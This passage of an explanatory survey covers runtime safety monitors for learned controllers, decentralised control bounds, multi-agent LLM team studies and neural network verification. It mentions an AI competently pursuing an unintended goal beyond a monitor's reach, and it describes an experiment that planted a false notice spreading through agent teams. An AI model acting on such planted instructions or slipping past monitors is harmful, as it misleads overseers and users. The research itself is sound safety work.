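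In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods on a wheeled delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. Before it drove, the team divided the possible bends into ranges of curvature and calculated a recoverable region for each range. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. During the drive, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts only states that are in all the matching regions.

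Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, out of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step. The maximum comes from 81,749 measured decisions and is not a proved bound, so Jäger and colleagues recommend a formal analysis of the timing.

The team used two fallback controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually returns to the path sooner. In simulation, starting a recovery with the slow fallback and then switching to the fast one let a faulty main controller stray 0.44 m on average before the monitor stepped in, compared with about 0.4 m with either fallback alone.

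The proof relies on a simplified model of the robot's motion. In this model, it was enough for the monitor to look one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The team simulated 4,000 runs on random paths and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. They then put faults into a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and into the physical robot. The largest deviations, in metres, were:

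| Steps the monitor looks ahead | Simplified model, random paths | Realistic simulation, circular path | Physical robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | – | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | – | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 | – | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. The physical robot did not end up where f(x, u) predicted, so by the time the monitor reacted, the fallback could no longer keep it within 1 m. Looking further ahead makes the monitor react earlier. The only lookahead that kept the physical robot within the limit in every setup was 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds. The robot then used at most 0.68 m of the 1 m it was allowed, so the main controller lost some of the freedom that the calculated regions had given it.

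In the final test, a neural network that had learned from a human operator drove the robot on an urban track. The team set the monitor to look 12 steps ahead, between the 10 that had failed in some setups and the 15 that had always worked. In three runs, the fallback took over about once per run, near a sharp final bend, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the route, which the team attributes to breaks in the path data. The network therefore did nearly all the driving, but the team found the safety margin by trial and error. Jäger and colleagues hope to replace it with a proved margin by adding wheel slip and delays to the model.

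### Verified and learned perception together

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary braking in self-driving cars. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design that adds a verified obstacle detector to a car with learned perception. The detector runs a conventional algorithm on data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A distant obstacle therefore has to be taller than a near one to be sure of detection. Engineers can use this formula to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the fallback brings the car to a full stop.

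The verified detector cannot identify which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may brake for one it would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

Certification standards prohibit safety software from relying on unverified learned information. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection can be an exception, because the original guarantee covered only missed obstacles. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whether or not the safety layer uses the lane information, just as a car with failed brakes is unsafe under any architecture. They prove that the guarantee still holds if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But the safety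 layer may not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then make both fail.

The cooperation adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose that, without the safety layer, the lane fault would cause a failure with probability 0.5 and the missed obstacle with probability 0.8. The chance of failure is then 0.9. The earlier design reduces it to 0.5, because it catches the missed obstacle. If the lane fault also has a 0.5 chance of misleading the safety layer, the new design reduces it only to 0.7. Such double failures may not be rare, because in the tests one network performed both tasks from the same cameras and lidar. Fog might therefore disturb both, even though neither uses the other's output.

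In each simulated experiment, every design drove ten times towards a parked obstacle that the learned system had been made to miss. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone always crashed, while both Simplex designs, which add a verified backup, always stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, nothing crashed, and the learned system alone finished all ten runs. Perception Simplex finished only one, because its backup stopped the other nine. The new design, whose backup can use learned information, finished seven. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either Simplex design and 10.5 with the learned system alone.

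The safety layer can also, in turn, alert the learned planner to an obstacle it has missed, request a new plan and brake only if that plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulator whose planner accepts such requests, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. No one has yet tested both kinds of cooperation in one system. The guarantee assumes working sensors and covers stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car, but not crossing or oncoming traffic.

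### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA sells carmakers a design that resembles Simplex. Its DRIVE AV software runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says the software pairs an end-to-end AI system, which learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions, with a parallel "classical safety stack" of conventional software. *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang gave the reason for the second system during a test drive, saying of Alpamayo, the company's AI driving model, that "we don't know what it can't do". The classical system follows established engineering procedures, which make it easier to verify that certain behaviours are safe enough.

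Kani, writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says the classical stack helps keep vehicles "within safe boundaries". NVIDIA also told S&P Global that its software includes tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors and make the system ignore unreliable results. These are the company's own claims, and in its announcements it doesn't specify a set of recoverable states or prove that the classical system can always take over in time.

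The switching rule also appears to differ from the strict Simplex rule, in which comfort plays no part. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) cites Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that the car picks the safest and most comfortable of the two systems' paths, usually the AI's. A system that weighs comfort against safety can give the same guarantee as Simplex only if it first rejects every path that leads to an unrecoverable state.

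*Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* (Langness, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mercedes was making the CLA's city-driving feature available to selected customers in California, with the driver still responsible for the car. The driver is therefore a further fallback, and a good record would not show that the two computer systems are safe without a driver. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) describes a test drive that October in which the car turned right too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. On an earlier drive in San Jose, the same reporter had found the car cautious enough to leave gaps in traffic unused.

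Kani also notes that Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. The award covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, so it is weak evidence for the two-system design. A comparison with Tesla, which relies on end-to-end networks alone, would be more relevant. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about equally often in both companies' systems. But drivers take over for many reasons, and a safety system meant for rare failures could be valuable without much changing how often they do.

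### Missed obstacles, unavoidable crashes and unwritten rules

The induction applies to the system's true state, but the monitor has only an estimate from its sensors. If the lidar misses an obstacle 30 m ahead, the monitor treats the road as clear and lets the car continue at 20 m/s. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions all distort the monitor's picture of the world. They want perception software to report "unknown" when it can't be relied on, so the monitor can respond. The detection formula in Perception Simplex is a stronger answer because it identifies the obstacles the lidar is certain to find, but it still depends on a working lidar.

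Making a monitor less sensitive to sensor noise can also make it miss unsafe actions. Jäger's team estimated each bend from a number of points along the path. Noise caused false alarms when they used few points, but using many could make the monitor underestimate a sharp bend and accept an unsafe action. The team accepted this risk on the physical robot and used many points to reduce false alarms.

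Sometimes no action is safe. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car leaves the set of recoverable states even if its controller has made no mistake. With full braking after the 0.1-second delay, it would still reach the pedestrian at nearly 15 m/s. Engineers can include such events when they calculate R, but the car must then drive at no more than about 13.7 m/s wherever someone might appear 20 m ahead. They have to decide which surprises to include, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. Stopping can also be unsafe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops at a junction may block it, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco.

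Switching can cause harm, just as AWS's automatic response to faulty health checks took healthy servers out of service. Nesti and colleagues note that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each works well alone. On Jäger's robot, the violations with a ten-step look-ahead occurred only in setups with two fallbacks, when the monitor switched to the faster one during a recovery. Engineers can prevent rapid switching by making the monitor wait until the system is well inside the recoverable region before returning control to the learned controller. They can also blend the two controllers' commands gradually. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight at it.

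Even a perfect monitor enforces only the properties that were specified. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, because a car can commit them while driving safely. The cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. When a monitor also predicted whether each command would break the mission's rules, the cars completed 73%, but the fallback acted about five times per run instead of once or twice.

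Engineers can add rules in this way if they can express them in terms of the system's state, such as its position, speed or remaining fuel. It is much harder to write such a rule for Christiano's worry, an AI system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A monitor for that system would need a definition of the unwanted behaviour, a way to predict it from the system's current state and a fallback that could still stop it.

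## Are decentralised systems harder to bound?

A Simplex monitor must predict the state that follows an action, which is easiest when a single controller chooses every action. When many parts act at once, each on its own information, the next state depends on choices that the monitor may not be able to observe. Vásárhelyi's experience with drone swarms suggests that this makes guarantees harder to get. However, Dijkstra's ring of machines is fully decentralised and has an exact worst-case bound.

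Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the task of finding the best rules for a system's parts to follow with the task of proving a limit on how badly a given set of rules can do. Decentralisation makes finding the best rules much harder. Whether it also makes limits harder to prove depends mainly on how strongly one part's actions can affect the others.

### Planning with separate information

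*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2002) compares planning for one agent with planning for several. The planner knows the possible states of the world, how actions change them and what each action costs. The agents' observations give them only partial information about the state. The planner must decide whether there are rules for the agents that keep the expected cost below a target over a fixed number of steps, no larger than the number of states.

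For one agent, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time. For two or more agents with different observations, it is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution of up to exponential length in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of an NEXP-complete problem, and theorists generally expect the same of PSPACE-complete problems.

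A small example shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Two robots share a doorway wide enough for one. Each robot's load is urgent half the time, independently of the other's, and each robot sees only its own load. In each round, if one robot goes through alone, the pair gains 3 points for an urgent load or 1 point for an ordinary one. If both try, they collide and the pair loses 10 points.

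A central controller that sees both loads sends an urgent load whenever there is one. It gains 3 points in three of the four equally likely cases and 1 point in the fourth, for an average of 2.5. Without communication, the robots do best by taking turns regardless of their loads, which averages 2 points. If each robot went whenever its own load was urgent, collisions would bring the average down to −1.

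The central controller can decide what to do in each of the four cases separately. A robot with an urgent load has to act the same way whether or not the other load is urgent, and its best action depends on the other robot's rule. In a single round, each robot has four possible rules, so a planner must compare 16 pairs. Over ten rounds, a robot that remembers its earlier loads can face 2,046 different situations. It can go or wait in each, so it has 2^2046 possible rules, a number with 616 digits.

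A single agent with partial information may have as many rules as two agents, but its choice after one sequence of observations doesn't affect what it should do after another. A planner can therefore work through the sequences one at a time and reuse the same memory. With two agents, the planner has to consider the choices together.

A limit for a particular pair of rules can still be easy to prove. For example, a one-sentence proof shows that robots that take turns never collide. The central controller's average is also an upper limit for any pair of separate robots, because the controller could imitate them. Taking turns averages 2 points and the central controller averages 2.5, so a designer knows, without solving the harder planning problem, that taking turns achieves at least 80% of the best possible result for separate robots. In this example, 2 points is the best that separate robots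 can do.

The completeness results are themselves worst-case results. They show that some planning problems are extremely hard, just as Klee and Minty's cube showed that some linear programs are extremely hard for the simplex method. The results don't show how often hard planning problems arise.

### Witsenhausen's two controllers

Separate information can make the best rules hard to find even when each controller acts only once. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published the standard example in 1968. A system starts at a distance x₀ from its target, where x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and shifts it by u₁, so the new distance is x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees x₁ with random noise of standard deviation 1 and subtracts u₂, leaving x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

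k²u₁² + x₂².

The first controller therefore has good information but is penalised for acting, while the second can act without penalty but has poor information. If the second also knew x₀, it could subtract x₀ exactly while the first did nothing, and the total penalty would be zero.

In centralised problems with linear motion, normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best rule is always linear, so the action is a fixed multiple of the controller's estimate of the state. Witsenhausen showed that the best rule is not always linear when the information is split between controllers. In the usual test case, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. With one of the best pairs of linear rules, the first controller shrinks x₀ by about 4% and the second subtracts about 96% of its reading. The expected cost is about 0.96.

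A simple nonlinear rule does much better. The first controller moves the system to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. These values are far enough apart that the second controller can almost always identify the right one despite the noise and subtract it. The squared shift averages about 10.1, so the cost is 0.04 × 10.1, or about 0.40. The first controller's action both changes the state and passes information to the second controller, which control theorists call signalling. In 2001 Lee, Lau and Ho reduced the cost to about 0.167 with a staircase-shaped rule that moves x₀ close to one of several values.

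The optimal rules still appear to be unknown. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1985 that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous derived two linked equations for the two controllers' rules and solved them numerically. They confirmed that linear rules are best for some values of k and σ and nonlinear rules for others. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) deals with the boundary between these ranges, which is a narrower question than what the best nonlinear rules are.

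Researchers have nevertheless proved limits on the cost without knowing the optimum. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) studied versions of the problem in which the state is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Researchers had already shown that, for infinitely long lists, rules that round the state to certain values cost at most a constant multiple of the optimum for all k and σ. Grover and colleagues derived a lower limit on the best possible cost for finite lists, which a designer can compare with the cost of any proposed rule.

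The problem also becomes easier if the designer cares about the worst case. *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) replaces the expected cost with the induced norm, the largest possible ratio of the size of the outcome to the size of the disturbances that caused it, and shows that linear rules are then optimal.

The two-value rule does badly on this measure because it can act strongly even when the disturbance is tiny. If x₀ is 0.001 and there is no noise, the rule still moves the system to 5. The weighted action ku₁ is then about 1, roughly 1,000 times the disturbance, and the ratio grows without limit as x₀ approaches zero. If instead the first controller does nothing and the second subtracts its whole reading, only the noise remains, so the ratio is never more than 1. In Witsenhausen's problem, splitting the information therefore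 makes the best average performance hard to find, but a simple linear rule still achieves the best worst case on this measure.

### Selfish drivers on two roads

Game theorists have proved useful limits for systems in which every part pursues its own interest. The economist Arthur Pigou described the classic example in 1920. Many drivers travelling from one town to another can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

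The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so selfish drivers all choose it, and each of them spends an hour on the road. A central planner would minimise the average travel time,

x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, an average of 45 minutes. Selfish choice costs 60/45 = 4/3 of the optimum.

This ratio is the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst stable outcome among self-interested agents divided by the best achievable cost. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the worst possible ratio is 4/3 for road networks of any size, if each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. An engineer who knows that a network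 meets these conditions has a worst-case guarantee without having to control the drivers' routes.

The condition on delays is essential. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead, so it is fast until nearly full and then slows abruptly. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour. A planner would send about 79% of them that way, and the average would fall to about 17 minutes, so the ratio is about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. Computer systems often behave like this narrow road, because their response times rise sharply near full capacity, as those of DynamoDB's metadata service did in 2015.

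### Agents that learn by trial and error

These bounds assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, but real agents may never reach one. They may keep changing their choices in response to one another, or the equilibrium may be too hard to compute. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) identified a type of proof whose bound also holds for learning agents.

Let s be any outcome, s\* the best one, and C(s) the total of all agents' costs in s. Now imagine that one agent i switches to its choice in s\* while the others stay as they are in s, and record agent i's cost, Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). Do this separately for every agent. Roughgarden calls a system (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum of these costs always satisfies

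Σ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the sum on the left. Therefore, C(s) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s). For μ below 1, C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

With many small drivers, as in Pigou's example, the inequality holds with λ = 1 and μ = ¼, so the bound is 1/(1 − ¼) = 4/3. With only a few drivers, each one adds noticeably to the traffic on the road they join. The inequality then holds with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

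The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that no agent gains by switching. Learning agents can meet a weaker version of this condition. An agent has no regret if, over a long period, its own average cost is no higher than under the best single choice in hindsight, given what the others did. Simple standard algorithms achieve this in the limit by gradually shifting towards choices that have worked well. If every agent does so, the average total cost over time is at most

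λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*) + (sum of the agents' average regrets)/(1 − μ).

Suppose ten drivers could travel for a total of 20 hours a day under the best plan, and after some months each has an average regret of 0.1 hours a day. With λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, together they spend at most 2.5 × 20 + 1.5 × 1 = 51.5 hours a day on average. The second term shrinks towards zero as they learn. The bound needs only low regret, so the drivers may use different learning algorithms and nobody has to inspect them. It resembles the robustness bounds for algorithms with predictions, which also hold without verifying the learned part.

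Agents can also stop short of an exact equilibrium. If each agent's cost is within 10% of the lowest cost it could achieve by switching, the bound rises only from 5/2 to about 2.9.

To use this theorem, a designer has to show that the system's cost is no more than the sum of the agents' own costs, and that the smoothness inequality holds for every outcome. In effect, the inequality limits how much damage one agent's choice can do to the others. Each agent must also have low regret on its own cost. Roughgarden gives network formation as a case where smoothness fails. When agents choose which links to build, one agent's change can cut the network in two and make the cost infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the inequality. Some other proofs still give bounds at equilibrium, but those bounds don't automatically cover learning agents. The deletion of DynamoDB's addresses in 2025 was this kind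 of damaging interaction, since one Enactor's action disabled the service for the whole Region.

The theorem limits the average over time, so individual days can be much worse. In an example adapted from Roughgarden, four drivers each choose among six identical roads, and the delay on a road in hours equals the number of drivers on it. If they all use different roads, their total delay is 4 hours. If each picks a road at random every day, each shares it with an average of 0.5 other drivers, so the expected total is 6 hours. No driver could reduce their expected delay by always using the same road, so none has any regret in expectation.

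The average total time is 1.5 times the optimum, within the limit of 5/2. But on one day in 216, all four drivers choose the same road and spend 16 hours in total, four times the optimum. The type of proof also matters. For a few drivers on parallel roads with such delays, a bound of 4/3 holds once every driver has settled on a fixed road, but it doesn't extend to drivers who choose at random, whose ratio here is 1.5.

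### Teams of AI agents

These theorems seldom apply to language-model agents, which are usually judged by whether they fail a task rather than by their total delay. The evidence on these agents is experimental. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate and seek a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to one another.

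The researchers released the study in December 2025 and later revised it. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and one of six sets of tasks, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the sets and the relative change for three kinds of team:

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
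|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The range from +80.8% to −70.0% depends more on the task than on whether the team is centralised. Financial analysis splits into parts, such as regulatory news and company filings, that agents can study in parallel. Making an object in *Minecraft* takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent could look up the recipe and check the inventory almost instantly, but a centralised team gave these jobs to separate agents and spent its budget on messages instead of the task.

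Decentralised teams did best on web research and office work, with relative gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. They also lost less than centralised teams on the planning tasks. Centralised teams did better on financial analysis and software repair. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent, and independent teams did 1.7% better.

The study's figures for error amplification seem to favour central control. Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, relative to 1 for a single agent. Decentralised teams, whose members check each other's work, amplify errors less than half as much as independent teams, whose members never do, but still well above the level of centralised teams.

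These numbers also measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers, and they are estimated from records of the text the agents produced. When Kim and colleagues divided a team's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's, they found ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Across tasks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. Some kind of checking clearly helped teams, but checking by an orchestrator worked no better overall than debate among peers.

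Teams with an orchestrator made slightly fewer errors of some kinds than decentralised teams. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases in centralised teams, 11.5% in decentralised teams and 16.8% in independent ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what, occurred in 1.8% of cases with central control and 3.2% without it. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, whose agents had to follow centralised and decentralised communication at once, so a mixed design can have more ways to fail than either of the designs it combines.

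The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. It explained about 37% of the variation in performance among configurations left out of the fitting, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. A simpler version using only the AI models' ability and the numbers of tools and agents already explained 36%, so measurements of coordination added very little. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own. However, the statistical model picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out, which makes it more useful for ranking designs than for predicting their success rates.

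The study's strongest statistical support was for the finding that a team helps less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models succeed alone on many more tasks, so the gains in the table may now be smaller.

A team's average success is also a poor guide to its reliability. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, gave 89 command-line tasks to teams of one, three, five and seven agents, all using the small model GPT-5-mini. Mean success rose from 29.6% to 34.1% and 34.8%, then fell to 31.5%. At every team size, fewer than half of the tasks solved at least once were solved in every run. The seven-agent team still had a higher average than the single agent, but the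 average number of agent timeouts rose from about 3 to 50.

Sander and colleagues' results show that adding agents can improve average performance without making the system more dependable. They suggest that later agents tend to accept an earlier agent's reading of the task, so an agent that tests the work may share the mistake it should find. The results don't show whether a central controller would have been more consistent, because all the teams followed a similar sequence with optional loops.

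### Errors that start at the hub

An orchestrator can catch other agents' errors but can also spread its own. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single error spreads through different networks of language-model agents in *From Spark to Fire*. In one experiment, they gave a meaningless code word to one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They then fitted a model in which an agent that has adopted the word passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β.

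The fitted β, the chance per round that an agent adopts the word from one agent that already has, was 0.67 in a network where all messages pass through a hub and 0.37 in a network where every agent reads every other. But peer networks have more links. If an agent in the peer network reads four agents that have all adopted the word, its chance of adopting it in the next round is 1 − (1 − 0.37)⁴, or about 84%. The word spread faster in the hub network, but the peer network was hardly safer, since the word had reached 98.2% of its agents by the end, compared with 100% in the hub network.

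Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. The notice reached every agent in five of the six, including both peer networks, where it did so within three steps. Some of these teams had an agent assigned to review the others' work.

In networks with a hub, an error that began at the hub reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached on average only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another, because the hub usually didn't pass it on. If each of the four agents were equally likely to make the first error, the average spread would be (100 + 3 × 9.7)/4, or about 32%, in the first framework and about 37% in the second. In the peer networks it was 100%, so central control gave a better average here but the same worst case.

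This helps reconcile the two studies. An orchestrator that checks its workers can stop many of their errors, as Kim and colleagues found, but nothing in these teams reliably stopped the orchestrator's own errors. A designer who wants a better worst case could concentrate checks on the orchestrator, whereas a peer network has no equally obvious place to put them.

The method partly explains the high rates of spread. The researchers wrote the outdated notice into an agent's basic instructions, which language models tend to follow. Repeating a meaningless code word is also easier than being persuaded by a false claim, and the teams had only three to five agents. Comparing the starting points is more informative than the absolute rates, because the researchers planted the same kind of error at both.

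### Markets and central planning

Engineers compared central and decentralised control long before language models existed. In market-based control, the parts of a system use money or tokens to buy resources such as computing time, so they are coordinated by prices rather than central commands. In *Centralized vs. Market-based and Decentralized Decision-Making*, Moyaux and McBurney (2008) reviewed simulations and real-world evidence from computer science and economics. They found that market-based and centralised organisations were equally efficient on average, but that the performance of the market-based ones varied more.

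Even when two systems have the same average, a difference in spread can matter a great deal to someone concerned with the worst results. Suppose both systems average 80% efficiency and their results are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the worst 5% of results average about 70%. If it is 10 points, they average about 59%. The best results improve by the same amount, so a company that can try several designs and keep the best might prefer the more variable kind. Moyaux and McBurney suggest that equal averages may explain why organisations tend to alternate between centralised and decentralised structures.

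The review is only moderate evidence that decentralised systems are less predictable. The wider variance it reports is among organisations, some of which may have been better designed than others, so it doesn't show that any one market-based system varies more from day to day. The categories are also uncertain, since in the economic data that the review cites, the state employed a similar share of the working population in socialist Yugoslavia (30% in 1953) and capitalist Austria (31% in 1966). Variance also doesn't show whether a system has a worst-case guarantee, because a market with variable results may have a proved bound on its price of anarchy and a central planner with steady results may have no proved bound.

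### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing comparisons usually don't isolate the effect of who makes the decisions, because they change other things at the same time. Vásárhelyi's drone shows follow a known choreography, while autonomous swarms have to respond to surprises. The published bounds for decentralised optimisation that Meunier and Hendrickx examined were at least ten times too high, so a weak guarantee may come from a crude proof rather than from decentralisation.

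A better experiment would run one task, such as delivering goods with a fleet of warehouse robots, both with a central planner and with robots that negotiate among themselves. Both versions would have the same robots, sensors, computing power and limits on communication. Researchers would prove the tightest upper bound they could on delivery time for each version, using the same methods and the same effort. Separately, a computer would search for the layouts, orders and faults that cause the longest delays. The faults would have to include failures of the central planner and lost messages between robots.

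Suppose the proved limit on delay is 12 minutes for the central planner, and the search finds a delay of 11 minutes. For the negotiating robots, suppose the limit is 60 minutes and the search finds a delay of only 13. The decentralised version would then be harder to bound, though perhaps hardly worse in practice. If the search found a delay of 55 minutes for the robots instead, the decentralised version would be just as easy to bound, but its worst-case delay would be longer. Researchers could repeat the test with 4, 16 and 64 robots to see whether the gap between the proved limit and the worst delay found grows faster for one version than the other.

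They would also need to run each version once with conventional rules and once with learned ones. Many of the newest decentralised systems are learned, so without this comparison, the difficulty of verifying neural networks could be mistaken for a difficulty with decentralisation.

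## Can a learned component be verified directly?

If engineers could prove how a neural network behaves, many systems would not need a backup controller or a limit on how far to trust a prediction. Computers can already find such proofs automatically, but each proof covers one precisely stated property over one stated set of inputs, which is often much narrower than what engineers want to know.

### What a verifier proves

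A verifier takes a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one step in each colour value, and Y might contain the outputs that name the same object. Such a proof establishes adversarial robustness around that photograph. For an aircraft controller, X might be a range of positions and speeds, and Y might be the set of safe commands.

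Testing cannot check every image in such a region. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can go up or down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. A verifier checks them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values.

A network with two neurons shows how this works. Most networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network computes

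ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. The result is the distance of x from zero, so it truly ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too wide, because no x makes both neurons equal 1. An engineer who needed to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 would get no answer, although the property is true.

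Splitting the input at zero gives the exact output range. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range.

Better verifiers bound each neuron's output with lines instead of intervals. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x cancels because both lines are written in terms of the input that the two neurons share, so the verifier finds the exact upper limit without splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split as well.

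Bound propagation carries ranges or linear bounds through the layers, and branch and bound combines this with splitting into cases. If the bounds for the whole region are too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks a neuron whose input may be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. It drops each case once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the others again. With n such neurons there may be 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons, so the method is practical only when the bounds settle most cases early.

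### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool had to prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and giving no answer scored zero. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost.

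*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track of 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won the previous year, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

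The problems came in 24 sets. These are the winner's results on six of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
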